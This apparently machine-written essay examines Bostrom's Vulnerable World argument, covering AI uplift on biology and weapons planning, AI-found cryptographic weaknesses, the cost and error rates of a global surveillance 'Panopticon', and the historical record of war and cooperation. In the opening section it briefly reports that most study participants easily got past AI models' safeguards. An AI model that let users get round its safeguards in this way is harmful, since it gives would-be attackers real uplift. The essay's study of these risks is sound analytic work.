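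AI makes a much bigger difference on tasks that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, a little over threefold. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI gave no advantage on one long virology design task, for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

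*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tested planning, a step between answering questions and working in a laboratory. People with limited scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with the help of AI, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used it. Some of the AI-assisted plans contained expert-quality instructions, but the study confirmed a material benefit only for radiological attacks. A model can make terrorism easier without bringing civilizational devastation noticeably closer. The planned attacks were meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and even if each killed 100 people, it would take 12.3 million such attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold.

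People who already know some biology may gain more than beginners do. In a trial that Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. None of the plans was fully viable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), suggests that people with some university training can ask better questions and judge the answers. It concludes that AI mainly helps with digital tasks. Physical work still limits lone actors, while an organized group can pool skills and equipment to act on information. States gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

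The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may act too late if they wait for firm evidence, or needlessly if they act early. Hong and colleagues, for example, ran their biology trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, and the models they tested are now well behind the best available.

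### How much harm would one success do?

Experiments on beginners can't answer this question, because the answer depends on what is biologically possible. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers then confirmed that it worked. Researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses were viable. But to cause a global catastrophe, a pathogen would need several properties at once, including the ability to spread efficiently between people and to make them seriously ill.

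Nielsen thinks there is a considerable chance that a virus with the worst combination of properties could exist, since known viruses have each property separately. That is reason to worry, but it doesn't show that one virus could have them all. He also describes mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Some scientists fear that immune systems wouldn't recognize these bacteria and that they would spread unchecked. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life publicly gave it up and warned others. In Bostrom's terms, they may have recognized a black ball while it was still in the urn. Their restraint protects everyone only as long as other capable laboratories also hold back.

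### Computer attacks and broken codes

Computer security is a clearer case of AI making a dangerous skill easier to obtain. In April 2026 Anthropic cited a large increase in hacking ability when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software first.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that by late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were warning that AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper. The companies said organizations had only months to prepare for attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure. A few days later OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios'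 *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The same models can attack the mathematics behind secure communication. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and to find a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

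On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both promptly told the US government, and they are withholding their methods. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the "post-quantum" standards that the US standards agency NIST had already issued. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia and eight large technology companies have also urged others to switch sooner.

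This is a real case of a dangerous discovery that its finders tried to contain, and it supports some of Bostrom's reasoning about secrecy. Two rival companies made such discoveries independently, so neither could have prevented the danger by staying silent. In their statement, they note that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. The statement also reveals to everyone else that there is something to find, much as Szilard's imaginary ban on physics would have done. The weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics, so years of apparently safe use were poor evidence of safety.

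However, two competitors and several governments have so far managed the response without a global guardian, because replacement standards were ready. Cryptographers had already developed them because they feared that quantum computers would break the old ones. After the July results, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), remarked that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it undermined all the hard problems on which cryptography relies. In that case, there would be no replacement to switch to.

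Replacing vulnerable encryption doesn't fully solve the problem, because new encryption can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Cooperation was also relatively easy in this case, because the companies and their government wanted to replace the vulnerable systems. An intelligence agency that discovered such a weakness alone might prefer to exploit it.

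None of these discoveries is a means of mass killing, so they can't show that a black ball exists. A successful attack on a hospital or a water plant could kill people, but far fewer than 1.2 billion. Halving world GDP for a decade would also meet Bostrom's threshold. A general failure of cryptography would be expensive, but neither company has suggested that it would do that much damage. The cryptography case is better evidence about how people respond to a dangerous discovery, though the circumstances were unusually good. The equivalent for an engineered pathogen would be a vaccine that governments had approved before anyone knew which disease to expect.

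## Why does the argument lead to surveillance and global governance?

When AI models found weaknesses in the old codes, replacement standards happened to be ready. Bostrom wants protection that doesn't depend on such luck and that would work whatever the next dangerous invention is. He considers whether each available response could provide this general protection, and arrives at a combination of preventive policing and global governance.

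### Ruling out the other responses

Bostrom has already set aside a halt to all technology, which would itself be a catastrophe, and a change in human motives, which would barely reduce the risk from lone attackers. Motives matter more when only a few actors have the dangerous capability. "Safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. A new biological weapon might for some years be usable only by specialists in one type of laboratory, and employers could screen those people closely. But better motives and screening protect against only some vulnerabilities, and sometimes only until the technology becomes easier to use.

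Secrecy fails because other people can make the same discovery and because science has few institutions for keeping dangerous results secret. Most government secrecy rules exist to protect military and intelligence secrets, and an author rejected by one journal can try another or post the paper online. When scientists argued over whether to publish certain bird flu results, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom acknowledges that a successful cover-up might leave no public record, so the known cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is.

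Restricting materials works when a weapon needs something scarce, like plutonium, but not when the ingredients are easy to get. In biology, existing controls focus on samples of dangerous organisms, although information and techniques increasingly matter more. An attacker can also look for a country with laxer rules. Deterrence fails against people who would accept any punishment, even if the police caught all of them afterwards.

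More caution would help mainly with Type-0 vulnerabilities, in which a discovery causes a disaster by accident. Even then, it helps only if less careful people don't go ahead with what the first careful person decided not to do. Risk assessment lowers the risk only if it changes what somebody does, and it can spread dangerous knowledge.

This shows that no single response is a general solution, but not that several together would fail. Three independent measures that each stopped 90 per cent of attempts would together stop 99.9 per cent. Bostrom's own solution also combines measures, because he concedes that surveillance alone would not stop two states from attacking each other. His best reply is that the weaker measures can all fail together, as secrecy and material controls do in his "easy nukes" scenario. The disagreement is then about how likely a weapon like the one in that scenario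 is, compared with one that needs a scarce ingredient or rare skills.

### Which vulnerabilities need which remedy?

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 ("easy nukes") | Essential | Essential if any state won't police its own people |
| Type-2a ("safe first strike") | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type-2b ("worse global warming") | Usually unnecessary | Essential, to prevent free-riding |
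| Type-0 ("surprising strangelets") | Little direct help | Helpful only if it makes decisions more cautious or better informed |

Type-1 vulnerabilities can require both surveillance and global governance. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to police its population with almost perfect reliability. If 8,200 people worldwide would attempt such an attack, exempting a country with 1 per cent of the world's population would leave about 82 of them unwatched, even if no attackers moved there. Bostrom likens a state that refused to police its population this way to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the refusing state was otherwise well governed and was following a constitution that protects privacy.

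He thinks "safe first strike" would be trivial to solve once effective global governance existed. The governing body would order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary, or might keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. But most of the problem lies in creating a body that could disarm every nuclear power. Better domestic surveillance might help by making arms treaties easier to verify. It could also make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. The world might become more dangerous if states perfected policing before there was any way to settle disputes between them.

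Governments rarely need to intercept anyone to deal with Type-2b vulnerabilities. With dangerous emissions, for example, they can punish polluters afterwards, because the emissions take time to build up and it doesn't matter if a few polluters go unpunished. Bostrom's exception is the "runaway mob", in which a mob kills everyone it meets who refuses to join and so keeps growing. A new technology that made criminal organizations much easier to expand could have a similar effect.

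The argument supports only narrow powers, at least in principle. The police would need to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and the global institution would need to settle only disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings as the recording arrives. If something looks suspicious, the AI sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens.

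The officer can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may arrest them. People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

The Orwellian names are meant to remind readers how people could misuse the system. To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both people and software monitor the officers. Encrypting messages would not keep them private, because the cameras would record whatever people typed or read. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized feed, which goes to the authorities if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened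 concern" wear tags. This would be much less intrusive but would miss anyone who had never attracted attention.

Bostrom calculates that if the system's cost fell to about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He doesn't estimate what it would cost now. At $140 each, covering 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year, so world GDP would have to exceed $115 trillion for the total to stay below 1 per cent.

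When he published the paper in 2019, world GDP was a little under $90 trillion at market exchange rates and over $130 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. With the 7.7 billion people then alive, the system would have cost about 1.2 per cent of GDP on the first measure and 0.8 per cent on the second, so the claim held only at purchasing power parity. Growth and inflation have since raised GDP at market rates to roughly $120 trillion, so the claim now holds on both measures, though only just at market rates. Market rates are probably the better guide for cameras, chips and data centres, which poor countries mostly buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity suits the officers' wages.

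A budget of $140 a year is 1.6 cents an hour for the device, transmission, storage, analysis and staff. AI is making the analysis cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic reduction in the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sorts police body-camera footage for human review and can run on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. In a test on about 1,000 recordings from the police in Rochester, New York, it classed 67.4 per cent of 30-second windows as boring and 3.5 per cent as footage that somebody must watch. If the Panopticon sent 3.5 per cent of its feeds to officers, they would be watching 287 million people at any moment. Police cameras record far more trouble than most people see, so the Panopticon's share should be much lower.

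Accuracy is a bigger obstacle at present. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four systems on 27 British police recordings totalling 118 minutes. The footage did not support 13.6 per cent of the events reported by the best overall system, which also attributed 27.7 per cent of utterances to the wrong speaker. All four systems did worse on long or noisy recordings, which a device worn all day would constantly produce. The recordings were a small stress test with too many dramatic incidents to be representative, so a future Panopticon's error rates could differ. But the systems were looking for events such as handcuffing and Taser use, which are probably much easier to recognize than the early stages of making a weapon.

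### How reliable would it have to be?

Suppose 8,200 people attempt an attack every year and one success would devastate civilization. To keep the annual risk at 1 per cent, a system for stopping attacks could miss only about one attempt in 820,000. If it stopped 99.99 per cent of attempts, an average of 0.82 a year would still succeed, and the chance of devastation in the first year would be 56 per cent. Even a 1 per cent annual risk adds up to 63 per cent over a century. To keep the risk over the century at 1 per cent, the system could miss no more than one attempt in 82 million.

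The requirement is less extreme if the police prevent the attackers they catch from trying again. If the 8,200 are a stable group in which about a fortieth are newcomers each year, then only about 205 people a year will make an attempt once the police have caught the original members. The system would then need to stop all but one in 20,500 attempts.

How many attacks the police must stop also depends on how much damage each one does. If each success killed a million people, stopping just over 85 per cent of the 8,200 attempts would keep a single year's deaths below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. That would hardly be safe, since even stopping 99 per cent would allow 82 million deaths a year, and the total would reach the threshold in 15 years. Still, only the most destructive weapons would require the police to miss fewer than one attempt in several hundred thousand.

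The system must also avoid accusing too many innocent people. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the world's population each year, that is about 8.2 million people, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require the false-alarm rate to fall to 0.01 per cent.

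Flagging only one innocent person in a thousand each year, a rate of 0.1 per cent, is already a very strict standard for software that judges short stretches of video. The system that Keita and colleagues built starts a new window every 25 seconds, or about 1.26 million windows a year for someone it records day and night. To meet that standard, it could make only about one false alarm in 1.26 billion windows.

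An officer could dismiss most false alarms after looking at the feed. If the software flagged every person once a month and each check took five minutes, about 4.6 million full-time officers could do the work. But officers will sometimes dismiss a real alarm. If they wrongly cleared one plotter in a thousand, about eight would get past them each year, however good the software was.

The panel of 100 citizens could do better if its members judged independently. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of recognizing a real plot. The plotter goes free if fewer than ten recognize it, and the chance of that is about one in 2.6 million. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the panel misses about one plotter in 430. But a clever plotter could defeat this independence with a disguise that fools everyone, because all 100 people would be watching the same feed.

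### Building it before the threat appears

Bostrom thinks it would take many years to build the Panopticon and make it reliable, and more time to win political support, but the danger might arrive much faster. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. International agreement is also slow, and by the time one reluctant country joins, another may have changed its mind. Governments might also be unable to explain the danger without spreading the secret, a problem Szilard faced.

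In the "easy nukes" scenario, the destruction of cities would at least create political will. If a weapon can devastate civilization in a single use, there may be no smaller disaster beforehand to have that effect. The vulnerabilities that most require a Panopticon are therefore among those for which people are least likely to build one in time.

Bostrom suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a future government would only need to switch on. Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013) had already used the phrase as its headline. The article was about the writer Julian Sanchez, who had criticized the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records in a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate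 only with a warrant, and that they used scrupulously for many years. He objected that the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the hands of people who wanted to use it against the public. In Cato Unbound's *Rules and Architectures* (2014), he also rejected the idea that any surveillance architecture is acceptable as long as the rules for using it are good enough.

A serious objection to a standby system is that if officials can turn it on within hours of a dangerous discovery, a new ruler can do the same within hours of taking power. Years of good behaviour would be only weak evidence of safety. Sanchez points out that officials who abuse a secret programme try to hide it, and that the FBI's misuse of its powers over phone records came to light inside the bureau only after several years.

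Bostrom replies that designers could build in safeguards. Under "structured transparency", several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would receive only the information they legitimately needed. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, give the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. They divide the general task into five parts, which apply to the Panopticon roughly as follows:

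- Input privacy: software analyses the video without anyone seeing it.
- Output privacy: an alarm doesn't let its recipient work out unrelated facts about the wearer.
- Input verification: officials can confirm that the video came from a real tag.
- Output verification: outsiders can confirm that the software ran the agreed analysis.
- Flow governance: nobody can change the rules without the agreement of those entitled to a say.

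Cryptography can do some of this. In principle, homomorphic encryption allows a computer to analyse data without decrypting it, but even fairly simple tasks require heavy computation, which is a problem on a budget of 1.6 cents an hour. Analysing video on the tag itself might be cheaper, though graphics cards are still far from wearable. Keita and colleagues also link their system's records so that anyone who checks them can detect later alterations. This helps honest auditors but doesn't restrain a government that controls the auditors.

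Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, because anyone who supervises the watchers also gains information they could misuse. Suppose five keyholders must agree before anyone can use the system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are corrupt is one in 100,000. But if one government can appoint or threaten all five, the protection depends on whether that government can be trusted.

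Extra keys also make the system less reliable. If all five keyholders must approve every interception, and each wrongly refuses or responds too late in one case in a thousand, about one plotter in 200 will escape. Asking them to approve the system only once would prevent those escapes but leave them no control over individual cases.

Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. He warns that even a well-run system could inspire imitations without the same safeguards. Nielsen doubts that the Panopticon's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, but he still thinks it worth asking whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees that it would both protect liberty and suppress catastrophic risks. Most existing systems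 have had little outside oversight or competition, which encourages him because it suggests that obvious improvements remain untried. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet has apparently done much less harm. But Apple has no police force, so its record is limited evidence of how an organization with one would behave.

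Bostrom's other reply is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. Suppose the calm project carried a 5 per cent risk of totalitarianism and the crisis project a 30 per cent risk. If the calm project always made the other unnecessary, it would reduce the overall risk as long as the crisis project had more than a one in six chance of happening. These numbers are only illustrative. For the argument to work, the calm project's safeguards would have to survive a crisis. A frightened government might abolish them and keep a surveillance system that would otherwise have taken it years to build.

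### Could surveillance create more attackers?

All these calculations assume that surveillance doesn't change the number of people who want to attack. If Ćirković is right that totalitarianism radicalizes people, expanding surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual and start a vicious circle. He gives no data on the size of this effect. He also accepts that something like the Panopticon could be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

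The effect matters most if the policing is mediocre. If a system stops only half of all attempts, a doubling of attempts cancels its benefit, whereas a system that stops 99 per cent still reduces the number of successful attacks unless attempts grow a hundredfold. Where one success would be fatal, doubling the number of attempts would halve the share the system could miss, to one in 1.64 million.

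False alarms could produce an increase of that size. If one in a thousand of the 8.2 million innocent people flagged in a year became willing to destroy civilization, they would add 8,200 people to the apocalyptic residual and double it. That rate seems far too high for people who only answered an officer's questions, but less so for people who spent years in prison for something they never planned to do.

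## Does the record of war and failed cooperation show that humanity needs a guardian?

Premise 4 of the argument is that human institutions won't supply reliable policing and strong global governance in time. Bostrom supports it mainly with history. He thinks that states would probably fail to restrain one another from using a black ball, because they have often failed at easier collective action problems. In such a problem, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party has a reason not to. His inference has three steps:

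1. States have repeatedly failed to prevent war, and they have not removed the danger of nuclear war.
2. A black ball could pose a harder problem and leave less time to solve it.
3. States will therefore probably fail to deal with a black ball unless much stronger global governance already exists.

Nuclear weapons are his best example. The superpowers passed up a chance to make themselves safer by getting rid of most of them, which by his figures would also have saved more than ten trillion dollars.

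### Has war declined?

The first step would be much weaker if states were becoming more peaceful without anyone ruling over them. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over history, and that the decades since 1945 have been a "long peace" between the major powers. His critics reply that a few enormous wars cause most war deaths, so a long quiet period can easily occur by chance.

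Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on the 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths each. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. In his fit, raising the minimum death toll tenfold reduces the number of wars by only about 70 per cent. Large wars, which Clauset defines as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

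Clauset simulated many alternative histories to test whether chance could explain the drop. He kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95. In 62 per cent of the simulations, at least one period was as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimates that the present pattern would have to last about another hundred years before anyone could confidently distinguish it from chance. But a test that would take that long to detect a roughly halved rate of large wars can't rule out that the rate has halved.

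Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record of 565 conflicts over 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The largest conflicts are so extreme that the fitted distribution has an infinite average, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the data to remove the upper limit, fitted a standard distribution for extreme events, and converted the result back. For the larger conflicts, the resulting average was about twice that in the historical record, so the record probably understates the danger of war.

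Cirillo and Taleb also found that conflicts with at least five million casualties began about 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, a given 60-year period has about a 52 per cent chance of containing none. They conclude that the data are evidence neither for nor against a lasting change. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was also sceptical of Pinker. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found no sign that wars have become less likely to escalate once they begin.

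Other statisticians do find changes. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Fagan, Knight and colleagues used methods designed for data with extreme values and detected shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, as well as in the 1830s and around 1994. The question is still open, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) supplements the battle-death data with counts of words such as "anti-war" in millions of books to date any turning point more precisely.

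Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Pinker divides deaths by world population, which makes ancient wars look larger. Clauset objects that population has grown so much in the last 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline. His absolute death counts are better for judging whether states have changed their behaviour, but deaths per person are right for measuring an individual's risk, and Bostrom also uses them for his threshold.

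By that measure, one conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data exceeds the 15 per cent threshold. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, in the second and third centuries, may have killed 19 per cent of the people then alive. The figure is doubtful, because ancient death tolls are unreliable and historians often group many separate wars under one name. These deaths were also spread over almost a century.

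Nothing in the modern record comes close to Bostrom's threshold, which is now 1.23 billion deaths. Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million. Extending his curve to Bostrom's threshold gives about one such war every 1,600 years, or a 6 per cent chance per century. This extrapolation is very rough, because it extends to a war 74 times as deadly as any in the data, and most of the wars in the data took place before anyone had nuclear weapons.

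Recent conflict data weaken the optimists' case. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). Eight were between states, twice as many as in 2024, and 13 caused more than 1,000 battle deaths. About 244,600 people died in organized violence of all kinds. *Conflict trends*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo report that uses the Uppsala data, puts the total above 255,000.

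These numbers show that states still go to war. But even 255,000 deaths are only 0.003 per cent of humanity, and more conflicts don't necessarily make a catastrophic one more likely. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought each other in 2025 and then stopped, so the episode can support either pessimism or optimism.

### How close has nuclear war come?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine to force it to surface. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles approaching from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Bostrom adds that at one point during the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev,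 the plotters held all three of the briefcases used to authorize a Soviet nuclear launch.

President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom also cites a 2013 estimate by Lundgren, based on a dataset of near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. An even chance of war over the 42 years from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union corresponds to a constant risk of about 1.6 per cent a year. Over another century, the same annual risk would give about an 80 per cent chance of nuclear war.

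Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, both scholars of international security, thought the risk had always been very low. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, because no conquest is worth the loss of their own cities. Mueller thought that after 1945 the major powers had little desire for another world war anyway.

Both sides can accept the same list of incidents, but turning near misses into a probability requires judging how likely each was to end in war. If ten incidents each had a 7 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would was 52 per cent, compared with only 10 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance. Petrov's decision could mean that peace depended on one man's judgment, or that the Soviet system sensibly put a person between the satellites and the missiles. The record doesn't show which reading is right, so Lundgren's estimate is uncertain too.

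Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, cites a wargame study in which teams played out a war between the United States and China over Taiwan 15 times. Three games ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. With so few games, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 48 per cent, and players who risk nothing may be quicker to use nuclear weapons than real leaders. The games also assume that the war has already begun.

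Even if Waltz is right about the past, deterrence may become less reliable. Bostrom notes that better sensors, drones and AI are making it easier to find and destroy an opponent's weapons, especially if the arsenal is small. That would bring the real world closer to his "safe first strike" scenario.

### Arms control after New START

States have agreed to limit the danger from nuclear weapons. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now. Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* describes bans on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, and a series of American-Soviet treaties that culminated in the settlement at the end of the Cold War. Much of this arms control has broken down since about 2000. Deudney sees that as a failure by states to maintain measures that had worked, rather than as proof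 that arms control doesn't work.

New START, the last of the bilateral nuclear treaties, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving them without such a limit for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal between the two countries to do nothing drastic for six months while discussing a successor.

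Those six months passed without a new treaty. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

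On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won. Open Magazine's *'A nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026) reports that they also committed their countries to talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This brings China into the discussion, as Washington had wanted. But the three countries have only agreed to talk, and still no treaty limits the two largest arsenals. Before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that progress would require sustained work by diplomatic, political and military experts.

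This history gives qualified support to Bostrom's first step. States have greatly reduced a danger but cannot guarantee that the reduction will last.

### Problems that states have solved

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, and both superpowers supported it at the height of the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Success required every country to get rid of the disease, and no world authority compelled any of them to take part.

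Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. The rash made cases easy to find, no animal carried the virus, and one dose of a cheap vaccine gave long protection. Each country also benefited from vaccinating its own people whatever the others did. But while Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate smallpox, a secret Soviet programme was producing the virus as a weapon. Nobody could check whether a country had hidden stocks of the virus, even when health workers could confirm that it had no patients.

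The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of states solving a global environmental problem. Scientists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 they reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed to cut production. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals.

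A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes soon became affordable. Richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch, and members of the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The violation took years to discover, but damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly enough that the delay was tolerable.

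Nuclear weapons have also spread much less than people feared. Kennedy said in 1963 that by the 1970s there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and today there are nine. Deudney points out that many states could build a bomb with reasonable effort but have renounced it. South Africa dismantled the weapons it had built, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up those they inherited from the Soviet Union.

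Non-proliferation worked partly because fissile material is scarce and inspectors can monitor the large industrial plants that make it. The United States also helped by promising to defend allies that did without the bomb and by pressuring states that wanted it. A defender of the guardian could fairly say that enforcement by a dominant state was part of why non-proliferation worked. Even so, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006.

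In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a pasture, fishery or irrigation system can often prevent its overuse without a ruler or private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The rule was easy to check because neighbours knew how many cows each household kept. Ostrom found that in the arrangements that lasted, users usually helped make the rules, watched one another, and punished a first offence lightly. The communities she studied had between 50 and 15,000 members.

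### Would a black ball resemble these problems?

| Problem | Can others detect cheating? | Who has to cooperate? | What does one failure cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes, for patients, but not for hidden stocks | Every country | A local outbreak |
| CFCs | Yes, from air samples | A few producers and their governments | Slightly more damage |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Usually, because of the large plants | Dozens of capable states | One more nuclear state |
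| Shared pastures and fisheries | Yes, neighbours can see it | Up to about 15,000 people | Slight overuse |
| "Easy nukes" | Hardly, without intense surveillance | Almost everyone | A city |
| "Safe first strike" | Perhaps, with intrusive inspections | A few states | Devastation |

In every successful case, people could survive some failures and learn from them. Light punishment for a first offence works well on a shared pasture, but it is useless if the first offence kills a billion people. The "easy nukes" scenario lacks nearly every advantage that made the successes possible, so those successes give little reason to expect that cooperation could handle a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals can cause mass destruction.

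They are more encouraging about Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which many small harms add up. Bostrom imagined CFCs causing such a disaster, and governments restricted the real ones through the Montreal Protocol. A substance that did much more harm would give governments a stronger reason to act, although they might have too little time if the harm appeared late and suddenly. "Safe first strike" falls in between. Only a few states would have to agree, as with the superpowers' arms treaties, but each would be staking its survival on the others' honesty.

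A technology can also move from one row of the table to another. Synthetic DNA might resemble CFCs while a few companies make most of it, then come to resemble "easy nukes" once anyone can make it at home. Until then, ordinary cooperation could work if governments recognized the danger.

### Do past failures predict future ones?

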